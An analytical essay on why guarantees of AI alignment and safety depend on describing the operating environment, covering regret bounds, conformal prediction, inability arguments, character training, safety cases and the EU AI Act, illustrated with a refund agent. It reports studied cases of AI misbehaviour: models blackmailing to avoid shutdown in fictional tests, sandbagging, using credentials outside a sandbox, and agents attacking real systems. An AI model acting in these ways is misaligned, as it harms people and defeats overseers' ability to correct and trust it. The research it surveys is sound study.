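With ten policies and 10,000 messages, the regret is at most about 107, or roughly 0.01 per message. With a million messages, it is at most about 0.001 per message. To achieve the bound for 10,000 messages, the method cuts a policy's weight by about 4% for each unit of loss.

The shop doesn't have to describe its customers, but the bound only limits how much worse the learner does than the best of the ten policies. If that policy mishandles 30% of messages, the learner may mishandle 31%. The shop also has to find out what each policy would have done and how bad the result would have been. The regret calculation uses the messages that actually arrived, so it leaves out any benefit from a stricter policy discouraging dishonest customers from writing at all.

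#### Error rates that correct themselves

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give a similar guarantee for predictions. Their method predicts a range instead of a single value, for instance that between 80 and 120 refund requests will arrive tomorrow. The user chooses a target α for how often the range may miss the true value. The method has an adjustable setting αₜ, and lower settings produce wider ranges. After each prediction it changes the setting by the rule

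αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the range missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ determines how quickly the method reacts. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, each miss lowers the setting by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels out nine successes.

The setting cannot drift away indefinitely. If it falls below 0, the range includes every possible value and cannot miss, so the setting rises again. If it goes above 1, the range is empty and always misses, so the setting falls. In the long run, misses and successes therefore have to balance at one in ten. Gibbs and Candès prove that for any data, after T predictions,

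|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

If the setting starts at 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T, so after 10,000 predictions the share of misses is within 1.81 percentage points of 10%, even if an opponent picked the data.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, a version with a fixed setting missed far too often during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's miss rate, averaged over two-year periods, stayed close to its target.

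*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual ones, because it concerns only the average over the whole stream of data. A program can also achieve the right average while ignoring the data. If it predicts "any number at all" on nine days out of every ten and "no number" on the tenth, it misses exactly 10% of the time.

The proof relies heavily on the option of predicting "any number at all". Suppose the shop lowers the target to 1 miss in 10,000, starts the setting there and leaves γ at 0.005. A single miss then pushes the setting below 0, and the method has to include every possible value in each of about the next 9,800 predictions. For the refund agent, the closest equivalent would be to pass that many requests in a row to an employee. An agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file has no equivalent, because it has committed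 itself to one action.

#### When one error is too many

A limit on the average error rate doesn't protect against a single irreversible error. A long-run rate of 1 in 10,000 still allows an error on the first day. If the agent deletes the shop's only copy of its customer records, neither learning from the mistake nor making 9,999 good decisions afterwards will bring the records back.

The regret bound has the same problem, though less obviously, because it requires every loss to lie between 0 and 1. If the worst possible mistake costs a million euros, a loss of 1 stands for a million euros. The bound of 107 for 10,000 messages then allows the learner to lose 107 million euros more than the best policy. To get a useful bound, the shop has to know that no single mistake can cost very much, which is a claim about the environment.

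#### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Learning theory usually avoids such weak results by assuming that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) call this assumption unrealistic for agents in the physical world, because the world is far more complex than anything the agent could compute. Kosoy's research programme, infra-Bayesianism, tries to provide a theory for situations where nobody can make this assumption, as Kosoy explains in the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

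The main idea is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. An ordinary hypothesis gives a single probability distribution over outcomes for each action, while Appel and Kosoy's hypotheses give a set of distributions. The outcome in each round may follow any distribution in the set, even one chosen to hurt the agent. In one of their examples, a household robot, fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but only a set can describe what people will do, partly because people react to what the robot did before.

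The shop's hypothesis could be that if the agent asks for a photo, it will decide at least 95% of cases correctly, whatever customers do, and at least 80% if it doesn't ask. This says nothing about who the customers are or what they write. Each action has a worst-case value (95% or 80%), and the best of these is what the agent can secure if the hypothesis is true. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against that value:

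regret = T × (best worst-case reward per round) − (expected total reward)

When actions change what happens next, regret measured against the best action in hindsight, as in the bound for refund policies, can grow exponentially with the number of steps in a task. They therefore use a different measure, and prove that in environments with a limited number of states, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts, so four times as many attempts roughly halve the average shortfall. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a fast one can do as well.

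This greatly reduces what someone has to describe but does not eliminate it. At least one hypothesis has to be true and rule something out, because if anything may happen, the worst-case reward is zero and every agent satisfies the bound.

Irreversible errors make the guarantee trivial in the same way. Suppose a disaster would make every later action worthless. Appel and Kosoy's hypotheses allow the same possibilities in every round, so a hypothesis that is still true after the disaster must allow a reward of zero for every action. Its worst-case value is then zero, so an agent that causes the disaster on the first day still satisfies the regret bound.

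### Models that lack a dangerous ability

A chess program that can only output moves will not help anyone design a virus, wherever people use it. Inability arguments apply this reasoning to language models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes them as arguments that AI systems cannot cause a catastrophe "in any realistic setting", even with plenty of computing power and nobody watching. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) similarly requires that the system be incapable of the harm even without safeguards.

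Goemans and colleagues work out such an argument for cyberattacks. It starts with a specific danger, such as a person without technical training who wants to break into the computers that run a power grid. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Nobody can test this on a real power grid, so testers use substitute tasks, which are puzzles in which the solver has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. They measure how well people of different skill levels do on these puzzles, set a limit between the beginner and apprentice levels, and show that the model, or a beginner using it, scores below that limit.

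The conclusion follows only if a model that fails at the puzzles would also fail at the real attack. Clymer and colleagues add that the model must still fail after training on examples of success, and after anyone modifies it while it is in use. The testers must also be about as good as real attackers at thinking of ways to misuse the model.

#### Ability depends on tools and effort

A language model that can't multiply two long numbers on its own can do so with a calculator, so "this model can't multiply" is true in some environments and false in others. Search engines, other AI systems and skilled users also affect what a model can achieve. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes the boundary of the most capable AI as shifting with tools, permissions and operating environments. The phrase "in any environment" can't be meant literally either, because an expert hacker can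 use a model as part of an expert attack. Goemans and colleagues therefore ask how much the model adds to what a particular kind of person could do alone, which requires describing that person and their resources.

The tests must also bring out everything the model can do. Testers can give it a web browser and other tools, try many instructions and train it on solved examples. Goemans and colleagues suggest continuing until further effort brings little improvement. A government with a secret collection of software flaws might still train the model better than the testers could. A model might also deliberately underperform. Training on solved examples should expose most hidden abilities, but Clymer and colleagues say researchers don't understand well when this works.

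By the rule of three, 300 failures in a row are still consistent with a success rate of 1%. At that rate, an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts and tell when one has worked would almost certainly succeed.

Developers can allow for uncertainty about tools and users with a margin of safety. If a model fails even at much easier versions of a dangerous task, better tools are unlikely to make it dangerous. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe whoever uses it. For a model this weak, the argument is convincing without a detailed account of its users. The closer a model gets to the dangerous ability, the more the developer has to know about who will use it and with what tools.

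Goemans and colleagues must also account for attacks that nobody has thought of. They divide attacks into conventional and novel ones, which covers every attack by definition, much like Karni and Vierø's "none of the above". Testers can examine the conventional attacks, but for novel ones the argument relies on the developer noticing them after release and reacting in time. If anyone can download the model, the developer cannot withdraw it. Goemans and colleagues say that uncertainty about whether such an analysis is complete is perhaps the core challenge for arguments of this kind.

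#### Rising ability since 2024

According to Goemans and colleagues, developers in 2024 mostly defended the safety of their models by arguing that the models lacked dangerous capabilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also used this kind of argument, called an inability argument, to sketch how a developer might defend the safety of a widely used general-purpose model. Goemans and colleagues still considered cyberattacks by AI systems acting on their own to be speculative.

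This is no longer true of the most capable models. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test in July 2026, agents attacked people and organisations outside the test, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions "cyber exploits directed at real people and systems" as one reason Anthropic's researchers changed their priorities. One such case refutes the claim that a model can't carry out any such attack even without safeguards, while thousands of failed attempts could support the claim but not prove it. The claim may still be true of more demanding attacks, or of other dangers.

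Clymer and colleagues expected this. They rated inability arguments as strong for weak models but poor for powerful ones, because a system that could automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some dangerous abilities. Developers of such systems have to argue instead that safeguards will prevent harm or that the system will choose not to cause it. The argument about safeguards depends on the environment.

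Even a sound inability argument doesn't guarantee aligned behaviour. A model too weak to attack a power grid can still lie to a customer or refund the wrong person. The argument covers a short list of catastrophes by showing that the model would fail to cause them, regardless of what it would do if it could succeed.

### Good character in new situations

A shop can hire someone to handle refunds without listing every message they might receive. It checks their references, watches them for a few weeks and then expects them to behave sensibly when something new happens. If a model had good values, perhaps the shop could trust it in the same way. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants them to have. The company acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude might not always behave as described.

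Training can support a guarantee without a description of the environment only if it produces values that carry over to new situations, not just good habits in the situations that appeared in training. Researchers call this generalisation and can test it by training a model on one kind of situation and examining it in another.

#### Training that carried over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes did serious wrong in fictional tests to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. For example, a model that had read about an engineer's affair in company emails might threaten to reveal it unless the engineer cancelled the shutdown. The researchers attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tools. That training had been sufficient for chat assistants, but the good behaviour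 didn't carry over to agents.

The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on several sets of examples. They measured how often each version misbehaved in three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Claude resists similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
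| Claude resists them and reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Claude advises users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice examples are the best evidence for character. They were ordinary chats about someone else's dilemma, while the tests put the model in a dilemma and let it act. Training on the advice chats achieved the same result as the direct training with a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score in a broader automated audit, where the direct training did not reduce misbehaviour.

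The quality of the advice mattered. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and without this step the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of 1%. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later training by trial and error.

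In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The methods improved a model's scores on public tests, and the best ones also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Researchers already knew how to measure all ten kinds of failure, so the experiments don't show whether this approach would work on a kind nobody has identified.

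#### Training that did not carry over

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar but less successful attempt, which trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems before the stage that teaches it to reason. Documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the reasoning training. In more realistic tests with chats and agents, it made little difference whether the documents had described good or bad behaviour.

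Anthropic's and OpenAI's experiments don't contradict each other, because they used different models, documents and later training. But they show that a developer can't assume such training will carry over. Lindsey, also at Anthropic and writing seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Consistent with this, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained directly on temptations like those in the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

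A model's statements about its values are also weak evidence of what it will do. Claude Mythos 5, for instance, continued an attack that it had called harmful. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models gave different answers when asked about Claude's beliefs and about their own.

#### From good evidence to a guarantee

Kutasov and colleagues say that a rate of 0% in their tests is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations". Even if a trained character carried over to 20 new kinds of situation, drawn at random from those the model will meet, it could fail in up to 14% of kinds, at 95% confidence. That bound requires a random sample, and nobody has a list of kinds to draw one from.

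One important kind of situation is especially hard to include in tests. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI system could really succeed in acting against the people responsible for it. Testers can't safely create such a situation, and a model may recognise an imitation as a test. They therefore have to infer behaviour on dangerous inputs from behaviour on safe ones, but a badly motivated system might respond to exactly the difference between the two.

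The comparison with people is also less favourable than it seems. Employers know a lot about how people behave and can expect a new employee to be similar, but nobody has comparable experience with a new model. Even so, employers don't treat good character as a guarantee, which is why many companies require two signatures for a large payment. And if one employee has a strange blind spot, the others probably don't share it, whereas every copy of a model has the same one.

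Some parts of good character don't depend on the environment. A system is honest if it never states what it believes to be false, so its honesty depends only on its beliefs and statements. If researchers could read a model's beliefs reliably and prove that its statements match them for every input, they would have guaranteed one part of aligned behaviour without describing the outside world. The premise that alignment always depends on outside facts is therefore too broad. But such a proof would have to cover every input a language model can receive, and nobody knows how to do that. An honest refund agent could also pay the wrong person, because good values aren't enough to identify which customers are lying.

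The shop could instead require only that the agent do what a conscientious employee would do with the same information. Whether an action meets that standard still depends on how often customers lie, which the agent can't see. Suppose a customer asks for 20 euros back and sends a photo of a broken plate. Paying at once is reasonable if one such photo in 100 is fake but careless if half of them are, even though the message and the photo are the same in both cases. The agent's estimate of how many are fake usually comes from its training data. To guarantee that the agent acts conscientiously, the shop would need to know whether that estimate is right for its own customers.

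## Safety claims for general-purpose systems

Even without a guarantee, someone has to decide whether a system is safe enough to use and put the reasons in writing. Engineers in many safety-critical industries do this in a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a widely used definition from a British defence standard, in which a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". A company that sells a language model for any purpose cannot specify the application or the operating environment.

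### Why a safety case names an environment

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil and gas industry adopted them after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. Under this approach, the regulator sets goals, and the operator, who knows the plant best, has to show how the plant meets them.

Habli and colleagues describe a machine-learning program that recommended doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden large change in dose can seriously harm these patients. The program recommended a jump of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made one in 3% of the same cases. The researchers reduced the program's figure to 8% by changing its inputs and penalising such jumps in training. They could do this because they knew the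 drug, the patients and what clinicians normally do. A developer who knew only that the program "gives advice" would have had no reason to measure jumps in dose.

A safety case that names its environment can still be poor. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

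Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that engineers can predict a system's hazards from its function and its surroundings. This usual starting point is not available for a general-purpose language model, because engineers would have to consider every function that anyone might give it, in every place. Bloomfield and Rushby add that such a model should perhaps meet a higher standard than any single application, because it faces more demands. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in a million requests. A shop that sends it 1,000 requests a day would see a failure about every three years, but 10,000 companies each sending that many would see about ten failures a day between them.

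### The case for narrower systems

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. On this view, safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators, procedures and equipment, so a model can't be safe in isolation. Dobbe also separates safety from reliability. A facial recognition program that never makes a mistake can still help a government persecute people. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, but flights remain safe because pilots get new measurements and know how to react to sudden changes. Engineers therefore have to set safety goals for the whole system first, then work out what the model must do.

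The argument shows that "this model is safe" is an incomplete claim, but not that every system containing a general-purpose model is unsafe, so "oxymoron" is too strong. Dobbe is also cautious because nobody understands the inner workings of these models well enough to design around their faults. For many safety-critical uses, Dobbe would prefer less complex models that engineers can analyse.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, reach a similar conclusion about policing. To build a narrow tool, developers have to define the task, collect examples with known answers and measure errors. This work also produces much of the safety evidence. With a general-purpose model, a police force can skip these steps and just write a prompt. Asking an officer to check the output helps less than it seems to, because finding what a summary has left out means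 reading the original documents, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Relins and Birks recommend using narrow tools wherever they are viable, and pausing operational police use of general-purpose models until researchers have evaluated them for particular police tasks.

Broad training has advantages too. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) discuss Stein's paradox: when estimating three or more separate quantities, one can often reduce the total expected error by using the data on all of them to estimate each one. This favours learning from varied data, although El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that it does not account for the computation required or the risk that someone has planted bad data.

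Their definition of generality suggests a way to keep some of the advantage. They call a system general if outsiders can ask it to do many tasks, regardless of how it works inside. A shop could restrict a model trained on much of the internet to sorting each message under one of the 20 return reasons. The resulting system would be specialised by this definition, but Relins and Birks would still count it as general-purpose because they classify a product by the model inside it.

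The packaging matters when it limits the possible outputs. The sorting tool has only 20, and staff can check a sample of them against the right answers. If the shop merely tells a chat assistant to discuss only refunds, the assistant can still write anything, so Relins and Birks are right to treat it as general-purpose.

### An operational design domain for AI in general

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes defining an operational design domain (ODD) for every AI system, as is done for self-driving cars. Aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for a "generic" aircraft. Khlaaf likewise sees no reason to start with the generic case in AI, which is the hardest, and recommends that assessors examine each intended use of a general-purpose model separately. The proposed ODD has five categories.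 The table applies them to version B of the refund agent, the one that reads whatever customers write.

| Category | Possible entries for version B |
|---|---|
| Application | Refunds for one online shop |
| Users and others involved | Customers, staff who take over difficult cases, people mentioned in messages |
| Vector (where harm can enter or spread) | Messages, order records, the link to the payment system |
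| Protected characteristics | Language, age, disability |
| Assets | The shop's money, customers' personal data |

Assessors go through the combinations, list the hazards and rate each by its probability and severity. This can reveal problems that a rule about overpayment doesn't cover. For instance, if the agent demands a photo of every broken plate, it may turn away blind customers with valid claims. The agent would be doing what the shop intended, which is why Khlaaf objects to treating alignment and safety as the same thing.

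These categories are a useful checklist, but they don't clearly define which inputs a system should handle. A car can compare its position with a map, but no simple procedure decides whether a message belongs to "refunds for one online shop", since a customer might ask for a refund and legal advice in the same sentence. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the probabilities, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

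#### Small domains with their own guards

Bloomfield and Rushby assume that engineers can't establish what the model will do, so they surround it with simpler components, called guards, that engineers can check. They consider a failure rare if it happens about once in a million demands.

A guard that has to work everywhere tends to intervene too often or too crudely. One proposal is to use "micro-ODDs", small operational design domains that each suit a particular guard. In slow traffic, a car's guard might combine radar with emergency braking. On a highway, a better guard would look further ahead with cameras, interpret the images without AI, and reduce speed. A detector identifies the current micro-ODD and selects the guard. Each guard needs only a short description of its surroundings, but engineers have to be confident that the detector selects the right guard.

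Bloomfield and Rushby develop this approach for vehicles. It might suit some of a refund agent's work even better, because the shop's software can always identify which tool the agent is calling, whereas a car has to infer what kind of road it is on. When the agent requests a payment, a guard can compare the amount with the order record. When the agent looks up personal data, another guard can check that the data belong to the logged-in customer. But no simple guard can determine whether a written reply is misleading. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards for language models often need AI to interpret the context, which weakens the assurance they give.

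McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, suggest checking such guards for common mode failures, like fog that blinds two sensors at once. Suppose the agent writes a misleading reply to 1 message in 100, and a second language model that checks the replies misses 1 misleading reply in 1,000 on testers' own examples. If the second model missed the same share in use, a customer would receive a misleading reply once in 100,000 messages. But if it has learned from similar text and shares half of the agent's misunderstandings, it would miss about half of the misleading replies, and a customer would receive one about once in 200 messages.

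### Joining the model to its use

McDermid and colleagues call work on the model itself "upstream" safety and work on a particular use "downstream" safety. Upstream researchers ask, for example, whether a model can escape human control or explain how to make a bomb. Downstream engineers might ask whether a ship can safely follow a route that a language model has planned.

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument of Habli and colleagues is a safety case in which an argument about the model supports an argument about the system that contains it. The system argument has to cover what happens both inside and outside the defined operating context. It in turn supports an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk. Some behaviours, such as hiding an ability during tests, are worrying wherever people use the model. Habli and colleagues would have developers show with high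 confidence that the model doesn't behave in these ways, without calling the model safe. The safety assessment comes once someone has chosen a use.

This division of labour is sensible, but it depends on companies sharing information. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, apply the BIG argument to engineers who build other companies' closed models into safety-critical products, such as conversational assistants for clinics. They warn that the way developers make these models can be too complex for established methods, which assume a particular context. Only the clinic's engineers know the patients, and they don't know how the developer trained the model.

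*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises most existing safety cases for advanced AI because they begin when the model is finished and argue that tests have found nothing wrong. The paper argues that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because test aircraft failed to crash. It recommends starting a safety case before training and continuing it until the developer retires the model. This would add evidence about training data and design choices that a customer's testing could not replace, but the safety case would still lack a description of how the model will be used.

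#### Templates for a claim

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and finds that authors often claim a system is "no worse than" another without establishing how safe the other one is. Many also don't say how recent, independent or repeatable their evidence is, and at most a tenth connect their claims to monitoring after release.

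Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates for safety claims. A constrained claim holds only within stated limits, such as when authorised employees use the system with text from internal sources. A capability-limited claim depends on something the system can't do, such as connect to the internet. A marginal claim compares the system with an earlier version or another baseline. With each template, the writer also states what change would make the claim invalid. This is particularly useful for a shop that rents its model, since the supplier may update it without the shop's involvement.

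The templates can't supply the details of a safety claim. One sample claim is that a system is acceptably safe for summarising documents "within approved enterprise environments". Lee and colleagues intend this as a starting point for more specific claims. It mentions an operating environment without describing it, so someone still has to list the approved environments and define "acceptably".

### How developers argue without naming a use

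Companies that develop the most capable models fill the gap differently. As in an inability argument, they name a threat, such as a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon, and set a threshold for dangerous help. If the model reaches that threshold, the company has to add safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and Anthropic uses similar ones in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

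Habli and colleagues observe that such thresholds depend on more than the model, because the harm also requires a hostile person who can get materials and equipment. A threat is therefore a small description of an environment, with one kind of user and one kind of harm. Its advantage is that it applies to every customer, because a weapon is just as dangerous whether its maker used a chat assistant or a homework helper. But this approach covers only the threats that someone has named. Feakins and colleagues also question where the threshold falls, asking whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage.

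Such an argument can leave questions open. Suppose a developer reports a low risk that its new model will do serious damage. In tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a computer environment meant to contain the model), the model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3% of scenarios. It also often mentioned that it might be in a test.

The rating and the sandbox result have different scopes, and neither amounts to a safety case for a particular use:

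| Environment | How far the rating and the sandbox result reach |
|---|---|
| Sandbox scenarios like the ones in the test | The 3% applies directly |
| Real work in which the model could do serious damage | The rating concerns this kind of behaviour, but a model that suspects a test may behave differently outside one |
| A customer's network with other tools and permissions | The 3% doesn't carry over, because the model has different opportunities |
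| A shop's refund service | A low risk of serious damage leaves open how often the model refunds the wrong amount |

A customer can reasonably treat "low" as a reason to consider the model, but still has to find out how it performs in the job.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also separates systems with a purpose from models without one. For high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, it requires providers to describe the operating environment as part of the system's "intended purpose". This is the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under duties that take effect in stages, providers must manage the foreseeable risks of that use and of foreseeable misuse, and their training and test data must take account of the setting in which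 people will use the system.

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, so it can't require providers to specify a single setting of use and instead attaches duties to the model itself. Providers generally have to document the model and explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider also has to evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and reduce that risk.

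A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of a provider. Deciding on refunds is probably not a high-risk use. But if the shop lets the same agent judge which customers are creditworthy, which the Act lists as a high-risk use, the shop takes on those duties even if nobody has changed the model.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the Act restricts some specialised models more than general ones, which they compare to giving a family doctor more freedom to operate on eyes than an eye surgeon. The comparison is only partly fair, because a hospital that uses a general-purpose model for a high-risk purpose still has the duties that come with that purpose. It fits better before anyone has chosen a use for the general model, when that model may not have to meet the detailed requirements that already apply to a specialised product for a high-risk purpose.

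Dobbe objects to the Act's reliance on technical product standards, arguing that they can never be sufficient because safety also depends on the people and organisations around a product. The handover from model to system makes this worse, because the law assigns the description of the environment to the company that knows it, and that company may know very little about the model.

### Three claims about the refund agent

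The refund agent example shows how to fit a claim to its evidence. In each version, the shop wants to tell its customers and auditors as much as it can defend.

Version A reads only a form, and a computer has tried every possible one. The strongest claim is:

> For each of the 439,200,000 forms it can receive, release 1.0 of the agent orders a refund no larger than the price on the form. The shop tested release 1.0 on every form, and this release always gives the same answer to the same form.

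The phrase "Each of the 439,200,000 forms" defines the set that the claim covers. Without it, a reader can't tell a proof from a large test. The words "on the form" limit the claim to what the run tested, which did not include what the customer really paid. The last clause excludes random answers. The words "no larger than" must not be replaced with "correct".

Version B reads free text, so the shop has to rely on a sample:

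> The shop randomly sampled 30,000 of the messages that customers sent to release 2.0 of the agent between September and November 2026. Two employees checked every answer and found no breach of the written refund policy. With 95% confidence, release 2.0 breaches the policy on at most 1 in 10,000 messages from this source, provided the employees recognised every breach.

A safety claim for a general-purpose system has to state a failure rate, a confidence level, the source and dates of the sample, and a definition of failure. The sample must be random, because 30,000 messages picked by an employee would not support any rate. The source must be stated because the rate may not hold at Christmas, or after customers have learned which excuses work. Missed failures also affect the result. If the employees checking for breaches overlook one in ten, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from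 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 9,000.

If version B has a checker in front of the payment system, the shop can also claim that no payment order above the recorded price gets through. It should report this claim separately from the sampled rate, since the proof behind it neither lowers that rate nor becomes less certain because of it.

Version C also browses the web and sends email. The shop has no description of that environment and no fair sample from it, so it can only report what it tried:

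> In November 2026, release 3.0 of the agent completed 600 test runs on copies of 50 websites, with simulated customers. Two reviewers read every transcript and found no unauthorised payment or promise. In 45 runs the agent mentioned that it might be in a test.

This is a claim about the past. The words "copies" and "simulated" are necessary because readers would otherwise imagine the live web and real people, and "found" is necessary because reviewers can miss things. If the shop generated the runs independently and at random, the rule of three gives a limit of 1 in 200 for further runs of the same kind, but no limit for real use. The 45 runs are a reason to doubt that the agent would behave the same way in real use.

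If the shop replaced all three claims with "the agent is aligned", it would overstate each one. The result for version A covers one number on a form, but "aligned" would also imply fairness, honesty and everything else people want from the agent. The stated limit for version B allows a breach every two days at 5,000 messages a day, and "aligned" would hide that possibility. The claim for version C is a record of 600 runs, and "aligned" would turn it into a prediction about websites that nobody has copied and people whom nobody has simulated.

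The short sentence that the agent is aligned also has no release number or date. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, readers of the three longer claims can see that they describe an earlier release, but someone who has read only the short sentence cannot tell that the evidence is out of date.
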